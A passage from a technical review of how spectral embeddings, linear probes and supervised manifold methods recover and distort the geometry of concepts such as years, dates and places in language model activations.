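Locally linear embedding is harder to classify. Ting and Jordan found that it has no well-defined limit, because the result depends on how the user regularizes the weights. Wu and Wu (2023), in *When Locally Linear Embedding Hits Boundary*, obtained a limit by choosing a regularization that suppresses the effect of the manifold's curvature. Near the edge, this limit changes from the Laplacian's type of equation to a type that describes waves. In simulations, they removed the wave-type part by clipping certain points close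 to the edge. The clipped method may recover the Dirichlet condition. If so, a plot of its first two modes would join the ends of an interval.

### The edge condition for years

PCA of a language model's activations uses no neighbourhood graph, so it does not impose the Neumann condition. For a concept with two ends, however, the formulas of Karkada and colleagues lead to a different edge condition. Before centring, a mode f of their exponential kernel with eigenvalue λ satisfies

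λf(x) = ∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) f(y) dy,

where y runs from −1 to 1. At the upper end, every other value lies below x, so |x − y| is simply x − y. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to x multiplies it by −1/σ, which gives

f′(1) = −f(1)/σ.

At the lower end, the sign is reversed. Centring the data changes this condition for the cosine modes but not for the sine modes, which include the first component.

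The first component is sin(kx) with tan k = −σk. It is positive at the upper end, so its slope there is negative and it has already passed its peak. With σ = 1, k is 2.03 and the peak is at π/(2k) = 0.77, or 77% of the way from the centre to the end. The component falls to 90% of its peak value at the end, the same value it has at 0.55. On a scale from 1900 to 2000, it would peak around 1989, and 2000 would have the same value as 1977.

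The size of the effect depends on σ:

| σ | Position of the peak | Value at the end, relative to the peak | Other position with the end's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 28% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 90% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 99% | 0.86 |
| Very large | 1 | 100% | None |

The slope at the end approaches zero as σ becomes very large, which recovers the Neumann condition, and the value at the end approaches zero as σ becomes very small, as under the Dirichlet condition. These figures come from the exponential formula, not from measurements of a model.

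Adding more components removes the ambiguity. With σ = 1, the second component separates the end from the point at 0.55 by 38% of its range. With all components included, the squared distance between two values is 2 − 2exp(−d/σ), where d is the distance between them on the scale. This depends only on d and always increases with it, so no two years coincide, and 1990 and 2000 are as far apart as 1950 and 1960. In this model, boundary bias distorts plots of a few components, but the complete vectors are not compressed at the ends.

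An experiment outside language shows that a linear probe can be accurate even when the leading principal components are folded. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew points from a square and passed them through 256 random cosine functions and then an untrained network with 1,024 outputs. A linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly, but the first two principal components folded the square onto itself. When they trained the same kind of network to make the positions linearly readable, with a penalty on large weights, the first two components accounted for 99.57% of the variance and showed the square as a flat sheet, so folding depends partly on training.

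For two-dimensional concepts, Karkada and colleagues calculated embeddings for grids of 4 by 4 and 31 by 31 points, and found that the centre kept its shape while the edges were distorted.

Distortion at the edges can also come from the trained model itself. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) applied PCA to a transformer's representations of positions on 4 by 4 grids, using 1,000 random walks of 120 steps. The positions clustered by the number of available moves, which is two in a corner, three along an edge and four in the centre. These clusters replaced the grid's layout, so two opposite corners could be close together. Correcting for the Neumann condition would not restore the map, because the missing information is about position, not spacing.

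### How accurately a linear probe can recover the scale

Karkada and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a linear probe that uses only the first r principal components. For a concept with D dimensions, the unexplained share of the variance is at most

(6/π²) / ((r/Vol_D)^(1/D) − √D/2),

where Vol_D is the volume of a D-dimensional ball of radius 1. For large r, the bound falls as r^(−1/D). Halving it takes about twice as many components for a one-dimensional scale and four times as many for a map.

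The proof covers only periodic scales, such as the months. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 creates a jump from 12 back to 1 at the new year, but every component varies smoothly around the circle. The best probe approximates the numbering with a sum of sine waves. The amplitude of the wave with n cycles falls only as 1/n, and its square as 1/n², so the squared error left after R frequencies is roughly proportional to 1/R. On a scale with very many points, every sine wave is zero at the jump, so the probe predicts the middle of the scale there however many components it uses.

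A range of years has no jump, so the same kind of calculation gives a much smaller error. The table assumes very many evenly spaced points without noise. For the open scale, it uses σ = 1 and years from 1900 to 2000.

| Components | Unexplained variance, periodic scale | Unexplained variance, open scale | Year predicted for 2000, open scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 4.7% | 1983 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.9% | 1990 |
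| 6 | 17% | 0.3% | 1993 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.06% | 1996 |

On the open scale, the average error soon becomes negligible as components are added, but the error at the end shrinks slowly. With ten components, R² exceeds 0.999, but the probe places the year 2000 four years too early. A probe can therefore have a high R² and still make sizeable errors at the ends.

Karkada and colleagues tested their bound on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years, tested them on the others, and repeated this 100 times. They report that the training error fell at the predicted rate. A jump cannot explain that rate, since years are not periodic. Irregularities in real embeddings, such as the kinks around the world wars, are a more likely reason. Their results average over all years, so they do not show whether the errors were larger near 1900 and 2020.

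Adding components to correct the ends can also increase test error. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the training error fell to zero but the test error peaked. Ridge regression, which penalizes large probe weights, removed the peak. However, the same penalty most strongly suppresses the low-variance components, which straighten the ends.

### Shrinkage towards the mean

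Least-squares probes also predict extreme values too close to the mean, for a reason unrelated to edges. The predictions on the training data are a projection of the true labels, so they are uncorrelated with the errors. Their covariance with the labels therefore equals their own variance, which is R² times the variance of the labels. This means that a straight line fitted to the predictions as a function of the true labels has a slope of R², not 1.

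Suppose a probe predicts the years of works spread evenly from 1950 to 2020 with an R² of 0.8, and noise in the activations causes all the error. The mean year is 1985. On average, the probe predicts 1985 + 0.8 × 35 = 2013 for works from 2020 and 1957 for works from 1950. Predictions shift toward the mean in proportion to a work's distance from it, so works from 2000 are also misdated, to 1997 on average. This happens even if the model represents years along a straight line.

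The shape of the errors can distinguish shrinkage from an edge effect, but the slope cannot, because it equals R² whatever causes the errors. In the first row of the table above, where R² is 0.953, proportional shrinkage alone would move 2000 to about 1998, but the fold in the first component moves it to 1983.

An analyst can check for this by plotting the average prediction against the true year. Proportional shrinkage gives a straight line less steep than the diagonal, whereas a fold bends the line near the ends. Averaging many activations per year reduces shrinkage caused by random noise but does not remove the fold. Fitting the probe to all components instead of a few should reduce the fold, if there is enough data to avoid overfitting.

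### Measured errors for numbers

Few studies directly measure probe error at the ends of a range. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, probes that classified the number of characters on a line into 150 possible counts had a root mean squared error of 5 characters across the whole range. Like the model's sparse directions, the probes covered wider ranges at higher counts, which suggests lower precision at the upper end. The classifier also has no class above 150, so any error at 150 must be an underestimate, whatever the geometry.

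A logarithmic scale would also compress the upper end. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model compares two numbers, and fits the activations' component along one direction with p·log y + q, where y is the number. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 19 is almost seven times as large as the step from 90 to 99. This scale stretches the lower end, which the Neumann condition does not, so one can tell the two effects apart by comparing the ends.

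Changes in the number of digits can distort the middle of a scale. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared two descriptions of the distances between number representations in six models, one that changed smoothly with the numbers and one that added a jump where the number of digits changes. The description with the jump fitted better at all the main layers tested. The effect was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large at 100 as at 10, and there was very little effect at a control point of 150, where the number of digits stays the same.

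A study of the numbers from 1 to 120 would therefore find a distortion near its upper end that the edge did not cause. Extending the range to 200 would distinguish the two explanations, because a digit effect would stay at 100 and an edge effect would move to the new end.

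## Holes in the shape and gaps in the data

A hole gives a manifold an inner edge as well as an outer one. Paths must also go around the hole, which changes the distances that some spectral methods try to preserve.

### Why Isomap needs a region without holes

Isomap turns shortest-path distances into flat coordinates. It recovers a chart only if every shortest path becomes a straight line when the manifold is flattened. The flattened region must therefore be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Meila and Zhang state Isomap's guarantee for flat manifolds with a convex data region and a large sample.

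A circular hole of radius r breaks this condition. Two points on opposite sides of its edge are 2r apart in the flat chart, but the shortest path between them follows the edge for half a circle and has length πr, which is 57% longer. The error is smaller for points farther from the hole. For two opposite points at distance a from the centre, the path has length 2√(a² − r²) + 2r·arcsin(r/a), which is 13% too long for a = 2r and 6% for a = 3r. Many pairs on the same side of the hole keep their correct distances. No flat arrangement fits all these distances at once, and the closest fit enlarges the hole.

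Donoho and Grimes (2003), in *Hessian eigenmaps*, showed this with 600 points on a swiss roll with a central rectangle removed. Isomap strongly enlarged the missing region and warped the rest of the sheet around it.

In *Rehabilitating Isomap*, Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020) defend the method, arguing that the lengths of shortest paths through the graph converge to the true distances along the manifold even if the region is not convex. In their view, convexity is needed only to turn those distances into a correct chart. In one example, they placed 200 evenly spaced points on the outline of a 0.1 by 0.9 rectangle and 200 on a circle with the same perimeter. The distances along the two curves are identical, so multidimensional scaling returns the same circle for both. Its radius is 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the original circle, because straight lines across the new circle have to match longer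 distances along the curve.

The same would happen with a cyclic concept. If a model's activations for the months lay evenly along a closed curve, Isomap would draw a circle however much the curve bent. The circle would be evidence of a loop but would give no information about the loop's shape.

### How a hole changes Laplacian modes

The zero-slope condition in Laplacian eigenmaps applies at the edge of a hole as well as at the outer edge, although the method does not measure paths around the hole. On a full disc, the first two modes are f(s)·cos θ and f(s)·sin θ, where s is the distance from the centre and θ is the angle. Because f rises from zero at the centre to its maximum at the edge, plotting the two modes against each other gives a disc again.

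On a flat ring with an inner radius of 0.5 and an outer radius of 1.5, f has to level off at both edges. Solving the equation shows that it rises by only 22% between them. The hole's radius is a third of the ring's outer radius in the data but 82% of it in the embedding. The two coordinates therefore encode the angle and very little about the distance from the centre. Six modes come before the first one that varies only with this distance, as on the noisy circle, which formed a ring of the same size. A hole can therefore keep a direction out of the first few coordinates, much as a long strip does with its width.

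*LDLE* (Kohli, Cloninger and Mishne, 2021) compared several methods on surfaces with holes, each represented by about 10,000 points. Laplacian eigenmaps and UMAP distorted the holes and the regions around them.

### Shortcuts across a gap

Noise can cause the opposite error by linking points on opposite sides of a real gap, such as adjacent layers of a swiss roll. Suppose a graph joins consecutive years from 1900 to 1999 with links of length 1, and noise adds a false link of length 5 between 1910 and 1990. The distance between those two years falls from 80 to 5, and the distance between 1900 and 1999 falls from 99 to 24. The false link shortens 1,553 of the 4,950 pairwise distances, or 31%.

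Laplacian eigenmaps are less sensitive to this false link. If linked points are weighted by exp(−distance²), a correct link has a weight of 0.37 and the false one about 10⁻¹¹. A false link as short as the correct ones would distort the embeddings from both methods.

If each point is linked to too few neighbours, the graph can break into pieces, and if it is linked to too many, links start to cross gaps. With sparse data, fewer neighbour counts avoid both problems. When Kohli and colleagues thinned out a swiss roll, some points became neighbours of points on the next layer. With only 70 points, none of the five methods they compared produced a correct embedding.

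### Methods that rely on local geometry

Hessian eigenmaps avoid the problem with holes by looking for coordinates whose second derivatives are zero. The true length and width of a sheet have this property on every small patch, including patches next to a hole, so the method needs a connected region but not a convex one. In Donoho and Grimes's experiment, the method recovered the sheet and its missing rectangle almost perfectly. They warn that second-derivative estimates can be very noisy when points are sparse. Ting and Jordan add that the method degenerates when noise moves points off the manifold.

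In tests by Kohli and colleagues, LTSA, which aligns local planes, perfectly preserved the holes in a flat square. It deformed the holes in a swiss roll because its constraints don't preserve the ratio of length to width.

Their own method, Low Distortion Local Eigenmaps (LDLE), selects eigenvectors separately for each patch. It largely preserved the holes on both surfaces but distorted the outer edges. LDLE can also separate points joined by a false link, and it colours them to show where it cut. This makes false links visible, but LDLE also cuts real loops open, so an analyst still has to decide which links are false.

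### Real holes, missing values and separate clusters

Donoho and Grimes give two reasons why a region may not be convex. Some combinations of values may be impossible, as in pictures of two balls that cannot overlap, or the researchers may have sampled only part of the region. An empty area in a plot of activations can have either cause, or it can separate clusters that have no path between them.

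*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) computed embeddings of every date of the year with an OpenAI text embedding model, and the points formed a loop. The hole in the middle is part of the shape rather than a gap in the data. No date belongs there, because the year passes through every season in turn.

In the same study, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. But the researchers had removed colours with a saturation below 0.4, which excludes grey and many dull shades. These colours belong in the middle of a colour wheel, so removing them could have created the hole. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that the model encodes a cycle of hues instead of a scheme such as red, green and blue values, because the same selection would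 leave a hole around the greys in that scheme too.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations for the names of places, people and works. The first several principal components separated the names into clusters by type. Songs and books, for example, can share a release year, but no series of intermediate works connects the two types. If a neighbourhood graph has no links between such clusters, Isomap has no path along which to measure the distance between them. The graph Laplacian then has one zero eigenvalue for each cluster, so an analyst can count the clusters by counting the zero eigenvalues.

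### Shortest paths through activations

Modell and colleagues use the first half of Isomap. They link each representation to its K nearest neighbours, choose the smallest K that keeps the graph connected, and measure the shortest paths through it. They then compare the path lengths with the distances they expect, such as the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. Because they do not turn the path lengths into coordinates on a flat chart, the comparison does not require convexity.

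A theorem supports their use of path lengths. They assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values is a smooth function g of d², where d is the distance between the values, and that g decreases at zero. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Since g(0) = 1, a short step d along the concept becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0))·d in the representation. Summing these steps shows that every path in the representation is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path along the concept.

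The exponential kernel of Karkada and colleagues violates this assumption, because similarity falls in proportion to d instead of d². The measured length of such a curve would keep growing as researchers sampled it more finely.

#### Years in GPT-2 small

Modell and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small's representations of twentieth-century years, which Engels and colleagues had described as circular. Using K = 10, they ranked the representations by path length from the average for 1900, and the ranking had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the true years. On a closed loop, path lengths would rise until about 1950 and then fall, so the correlation would be close to zero. This is strong evidence that the years form an open curve in this model, although the representations were extracted with a sparse autoencoder and are not complete activations.

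Recent years were further apart along the path than earlier ones, so path lengths did not match calendar time. They matched differences in log(2019 − year) much better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year, but they turned to the logarithmic scale only after calendar time had fit poorly. For dates, they report a correlation of 0.97 with the expected distances around the year.

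#### What gaps would do to the estimates

Missing values would affect an open curve and a loop differently. The years form an open curve, so a missing decade would break the graph in two, and K would have to rise until a link crossed the gap. That link would be straight, so it would underestimate the length of a curved section, by 10% if the missing section were a quarter of a circle and by 36% if it were half. The higher K would also add links elsewhere, some of which could be shortcuts.

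A loop stays connected when part of it is missing, so the rule for choosing K would not reveal the gap. Without the December dates, the graph could still have a path from 30 November back through the year to 1 January. If no link crossed the gap, the estimated distance would be 333 days instead of 32, and the loop would look like an open curve.

Modell and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts can cause "enormous errors" and that researchers often have to remove links by hand. This risks circular reasoning, because deciding which links are false requires some idea of the correct shape. For example, deleting a link between 1900 and 1999 could turn a loop into an open curve. Short lists, such as the 20 emotions to which Choi and Weber applied Isomap, are especially vulnerable because every link crosses values that nobody sampled.

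### Withholding a country or a decade

A linear probe can make separate clusters look like a continuous map. Suppose a model had one direction for each country and no other information about location. A probe could map each direction to its country's latitude and longitude, placing every city at the centre of its country. The result would resemble a world map, but the countries' relative positions would come from the labels used to train the probe.

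Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this in 2023 by withholding one block of data at a time, such as a country or a decade, from the training of their probes. They then measured the proximity error, which is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the correct position than the prediction for the name itself. Random predictions would score 0.5. The results for Llama-2-70b, the largest model they tested, were:

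| Data | Block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

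The probes lost little accuracy when a decade was withheld from training. Their error more than doubled when a country was withheld, and it came close to the random score when a borough was withheld. The averages also combine two tasks, because a probe can interpolate across a missing decade in the middle of the range but has to extrapolate to one at the end.

In plots, the probes placed the withheld countries and states in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They note that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result. For example, a feature for being in Europe would help the probe place a withheld European country even if the model had no continuous map.

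In another test, they withheld entire types of names. For songs, films and books, the error in Llama-2-70b rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the probes still ordered the withheld works well by date. This would happen if each type had its own cluster with a similar timeline inside it. A probe trained on the other types would then find the right order but shift all the dates.

### Using more prompts to identify a gap

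An analyst can distinguish a sampling gap from a real hole by adding prompts for values that should fall in the empty region and recording the activations. A sampling gap should close as the prompts cover the missing values, whereas a real hole keeps its width. On a surface, halving the typical spacing between evenly spread points takes four times as many points.

For colours, the obvious additions are grey, beige and dull versions of each hue. If they fill the middle of the loop, the hole came from the selection of colours. They could also lie above the middle in another dimension, so that the colours form a dome. A two-dimensional plot might not show the dome, so the analyst should look in the full activation space for a path of short steps from red through grey to green.

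Separate clusters require a different choice of prompts. More names from the centres of France and Germany would only make both clusters denser. Towns on either side of the border are more informative, because their activations should be close together if the map is continuous and apart if the countries form separate clusters.

Averaging representations over prompts reduces noise that could hide a small hole, but all the prompts in each average must share the same value. Averaging prompts about January with prompts about July would give a point near the middle of the loop, where no date belongs.

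## Whether labels prevent the failures

An ordinary linear probe for the year finds one direction along which the year increases, but it doesn't show how the activations bend in other directions. Three newer methods use labels to recover the whole shape. They avoid some failures of spectral embeddings because they don't build a neighbourhood graph. However, each relies on assumptions that can affect the result.

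### The Manifold Probe, step by step

Modell starts from the superposition equation,

x = φ(z) + η(ξ).

Here x is an activation, z is the value of the concept, such as a release year, and ξ is everything else about the text. The function φ traces the representation manifold, and η adds the contribution of ξ. Modell assumes that z and ξ are independent, so the average activation for a given year is φ(z) plus a constant. The assumption would fail if films made up a larger share of the works from later years.

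A feature, in this method, is any function f of the year. Averaged over all works from year z, a linear prediction w·x + b equals w·φ(z) plus a constant, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of φ. The features that activations can linearly predict therefore reveal the curve's shape, apart from the directions it occupies, and a regression can supply those. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of many smooth, overlapping bumps called B-splines, f(z) = β·h(z).
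2. Choose f, w and b together to minimize Σ(f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f∫f″(z)² dz. Over the sample, f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution.
3. Repeat step 2 for further features, each uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.
4. For each feature f_k, regress the activations on f_k(z) to find the vector u_k along which they change. The estimated curve is φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

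For any fixed f, the best w comes from ridge regression. Substituting it into step 2 leaves a quadratic expression in β alone, and minimizing that expression gives the generalized eigenvalue problem

Mβ = νΣβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S.

Each row of H contains the centred spline values for one work, Σ is HᵀH divided by the number of works n, and S encodes the smoothness penalty. X contains the centred activations, and the matrix A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ turns a feature's values into their ridge predictions. The features are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Without the two penalties, each eigenvalue equals n(1 − R²), so the eigenproblem ranks features by how well the activations predict them.

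Modell solves the problem by alternating between two regressions. One predicts the current feature from the activations, and the other smooths these predictions as a function of the year. This procedure is equivalent to a standard method for computing eigenvectors, and it lets the algorithm set both penalties from the data in every round.

### Uncorrelated features that determine each other

Step 3 requires features to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose z is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The averages of z and z³ are both zero, so z and z² − 1/3 are uncorrelated, although z determines z² − 1/3 exactly. Like the second mode of the four-point path, z² − 1/3 is a harmonic.

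Suppose also that φ(z) has the coordinates z and z² − 1/3 in two perpendicular directions, and that other concepts add noise with a variance of 0.1 in each. The variances of the two coordinates are 1/3 and 4/45, so the Manifold Probe returns z with an R² of 0.77 and z² − 1/3 with an R² of 0.47. Returning both is a failure if the aim is a chart, because z alone locates every point. Recovering the full shape requires both features, since dropping the second would flatten the parabola into a line.

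Unlike Laplacian eigenmaps, the Manifold Probe should not find harmonics on a straight line. If the activations had only the coordinate z, no linear function of them could predict z² − 1/3, and the R² for that feature on new data would be no better than zero. The number of predictable features therefore measures how many dimensions the curve spans, rather than its intrinsic dimension, which is already known from the labels.

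Repeated eigendirections can still occur for a two-dimensional concept if the model represents one dimension more strongly than the other. For example, if activations predicted three functions of longitude better than any function of latitude, an analyst who kept three features would miss latitude. With latitude labels, the analyst can detect the omission by trying to predict latitude from those features.

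### Release dates and US places in Llama 2-7b

Modell applied the method to the release dates described earlier and to the coordinates of 17,381 places in the mainland United States, again keeping half of each dataset for testing. At every layer of Llama 2-7b, the most predictable feature of the release date was very close to the year. An ordinary probe for the year is therefore nearly as good for making a chart.

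Other features were also predictable. At layer 16, Modell took the best five and rotated them so that each would be close to zero over most of the range. On the test works, the rotated features had an R² between 0.34 and 0.44, averaging 0.39. Rotation does not change the total squared error, so the original five must have averaged about the same. A single activation therefore only roughly indicates a work's position on the curve.

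For places, three features were much more predictable than the rest at every layer. A flat map would need only two, so this suggests the map is curved. The best feature was also more predictable than either latitude or longitude.

The rotated features peaked in particular decades and, for places, in particular states. Modell takes this as evidence that the model's activations approximately separate decades and states. The rotation may have produced some of this pattern, since it selects for features with narrow peaks. Five smooth functions over 70 years can be combined into peaks roughly 12 to 14 years wide, even if the model represents decades no differently from other ten-year periods. Peaks whose edges followed state borders would be stronger evidence.

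Modell tested whether the curve affects the model's answers, using 1,400 works from the test half, 200 from each decade. For each target year z, Modell added 100·φ̂(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, at one layer at a time. Modell measured the probability that the model completed a prompt about the release date with a year within two years of the target. This probability peaked at layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's decade, dropped sharply after layer 15, and returned to the unsteered level by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as it did without steering, except when Modell steered it towards the 1950s.

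The experiment moves an activation by 100 times the distance between the curve's centre and the target point, which takes it far beyond the curve. The results show that the directions from the centre to points on the curve influence the answer, but the answer may not depend on the activations staying on the curve.

### Why the smoothness penalty does not flatten a straight line

Laplacian eigenmaps force each mode to level off at the ends of a range. The penalty in the Manifold Probe has a different effect, which follows from changing the best feature f slightly by adding a small multiple of another smooth function h. The penalty then changes at a rate of 2∫f″h″ dz. Integrating by parts twice gives

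∫f″h″ dz = [f″h′ − f‴h] + ∫f⁗h dz,

where the bracket is the value at the upper end of the range minus the value at the lower end.

At the minimum, the total change must be zero for every h. With many works spread over the range, the remaining terms are averages or integrals over it, so they cannot cancel the bracket. Because h and h′ can take any values at the ends, f″ and f‴ must be zero there. For the graph Laplacian, the corresponding penalty is ∫(f′)² dz. Integrating by parts once leaves the bracket [f′h], so the slope must be zero at the ends.

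A straight line f(z) = az + c has zero second and third derivatives everywhere, so it satisfies the conditions and adds nothing to the penalty. It maps the first 10% of the range to 10% of the coordinate, compared with 2.4% for the first Laplacian mode.

Curved features don't satisfy the conditions. The function z² − 1/3 has a second derivative of 2 at both ends, so the penalty makes the estimated curve bend too little there. The length of the affected stretch is proportional to the fourth root of λ_f, so halving that length requires a penalty 16 times weaker.

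Modell's map covers 58.5 degrees of longitude and 25 of latitude. On a full rectangle with these proportions, Laplacian eigenmaps would return two functions of longitude before one of latitude. A penalty on second derivatives is zero for a linear function of either coordinate, so under that penalty the rectangle's proportions alone cannot make latitude appear later. The proportions matter only for curved functions, where the penalty on a quadratic function of longitude is about 30 times smaller than on a quadratic function of latitude with the same variance.

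But the penalty can produce a shape even when the activations contain no information about the year. All features are then about equally predictable, so the penalty determines their order. A straight line comes first, then a curve with one bend, then an S-shaped curve, and so on, in the same sequence as the vibrations of a bar free at both ends. These features would look like a smooth representation of time.

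High accuracy on the fitted data would not rule this out. Without the ridge penalty, a regression on 4,096 activation entries, fitted to about 14,750 works, would explain about 28% of the variance of any feature by chance. Modell therefore measured R² on the test works and stopped adding features once R² stayed below zero. Modell also warns that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, and recommends reducing the dimensions with PCA first if fewer are available.

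### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, ask which of several candidate shapes best fits the activations. Their method, SMDS, works as follows:

1. Choose a shape and calculate the distance d_ij that it implies between every pair of labels. For a circle this is 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference between labels rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
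2. Apply multidimensional scaling to these distances to give each example three target coordinates. This eigenproblem uses only the labels.
3. Fit a ridge regression W that predicts the target coordinates from the activations.
4. On new examples, compute the stress S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σd_ij².

The seven shapes tested were lines and half circles, each with ordinary or logarithmic spacing, two versions of a circle, and a set of clusters equally distant from one another. The prompts described three people and asked a question about them, such as who had taken a bus first. The table shows the average −log S for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt and omits two of the variants. Higher values mean a better fit.

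| Quantity | Line | Logarithmic line | Half circle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 0.46 |
| Historical event, 1900–2000 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Duration, 1 day to 4 years | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Season | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | 6.85 |

The best shape for each quantity was the same in most of the tested models. The half circle for historical events agrees with evidence from other models that twentieth-century years form an open curve. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface.

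Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspace that SMDS found in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on three tasks fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but the experiment doesn't test the shape inside it.

#### What the score measures

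The regression in step 3 can discard dimensions, so the activations may not have the winning shape even if it fits well. If they lay exactly on the parabola with coordinates z and z² − 1/3, W could drop the second coordinate and the line would have zero stress. A curve that bends through many dimensions can be mapped to even more shapes. With enough components of Karkada and colleagues' open curve, a linear map can approximate any smooth function of the year, including the coordinates of a half circle or a circle. The ranking then depends mainly on which of these functions stand out from the noise.

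The choice of labels can also favour one shape over another. Tiblias and colleagues report that the same sentences produce a circle when the question is who acted first, but clusters when the question is who acted in a given season. They interpret this as the model's representation changing shape to suit the question. But the season analysis used four labels instead of 365 dates, so its target coordinates put every date in a season at the same point. The comparison would be fairer if both questions used the calendar date as the label.

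Labels with only two values cannot distinguish between shapes. When the question was about warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes had identical scores, and the seventh, the circle, scored zero because its formula gives the labels 0 and 1 the same position. For durations, Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their labels were logarithmically spaced, which could explain why the logarithmic line scored highest.

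In a control with shuffled labels, the circle's score for dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 1.93 to 1.00, so the regression does not fit arbitrary labels equally well. For times of day in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the score fell by only 0.07, which leaves little evidence of any shape at that token. Shuffling removes every kind of order, so this control cannot distinguish a circle from a half circle.

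The differences between the leading shapes were small. For most quantities, the best shape did not score significantly better than the next one to three in ordinary cross-validation. Tiblias and colleagues separated them by resampling the data 500 times. But resampling makes the average scores more precise without adding new examples, so even a tiny advantage can become statistically significant.

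#### When the true shape is not on the list

SMDS always ranks one candidate first, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the activations form three quarters of a circle. With no noise, the best linear map from this arc leaves about 3% of the variance in a half circle's coordinates unexplained, compared with 7% for a full circle and 10% for a line. By this measure, which is simpler than stress, the half circle would clearly rank first and appear to fit well.

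Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that SMDS tests candidate shapes and cannot discover new ones. For arcs, an analyst could replace the separate candidates with a continuous family of distances, 2 sin(αδ/2), where α is the arc's total angle. When α is very small, the distances are nearly proportional to those on a straight line. Setting α to π gives a half circle, and 3π/2 gives three quarters of a circle. Plotting the score against α would also show how precisely the data determine the angle. This method still couldn't identify a shape outside the family, such as a spiral.

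### Linear field probes

In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) introduced the linear field probe, which learns a separate vector Ψ(μ) for each value μ of a concept. The dot product Ψ(μ)·x scores that value for activation x. They proved that the geometry of these vectors fully determines which functions a linear readout can represent.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed the same distribution. They then trained a classifier on lists from distributions with a standard deviation of 100 to identify which of nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, each distribution had. Its test accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer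 0 to 0.99 at layer 15.

The nine vectors changed smoothly with the mean, and Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400. They put the cosine similarities between the vectors in a table, called a Gram matrix, and used its leading eigenvectors as coordinates, which placed the vectors along a curve. They stress that this curve describes how to read out the mean, not where the activations lie.

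#### Curves that the classifier can create

The vectors can curve even when the activations lie on a straight line. For equally noisy classes at positions t_i along a line, the best classifier gives class i a score proportional to t_i·t − t_i²/2, where t is the activation's position. A classifier normally includes the constant t_i²/2 as a separate bias for each class, but Sarfati and colleagues set the bias to zero for simplicity. The classifier can then produce the constant only from a component that all activations share, such as their mean. Its vectors therefore have one part proportional to t_i and another proportional to t_i², so they form a parabola, which is shallow if the shared component is large.

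Cosine similarity adds another source of curvature because it treats all vectors as points on a unit sphere, where no three different points lie on a straight line. Whenever similarity declines smoothly, the Gram matrix also has oscillating eigenvectors, like those of a random walk, so harmonics can return even though the analyst supplied the labels.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked only for nearby pairs, which they take as a sign of curvature. Representations that lie along a straight line could produce the same result. If the threshold stays between 300 and 350, the probe puts 400 and 450 on the same side and cannot tell them apart.

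Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. At the last layer, they moved activations for a mean of 300 towards the average activation for 700. When they steered in a straight line, the predicted distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. When they followed a curve through the average activations for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. This test depends on the model's output, so the classifier could not have created the difference.

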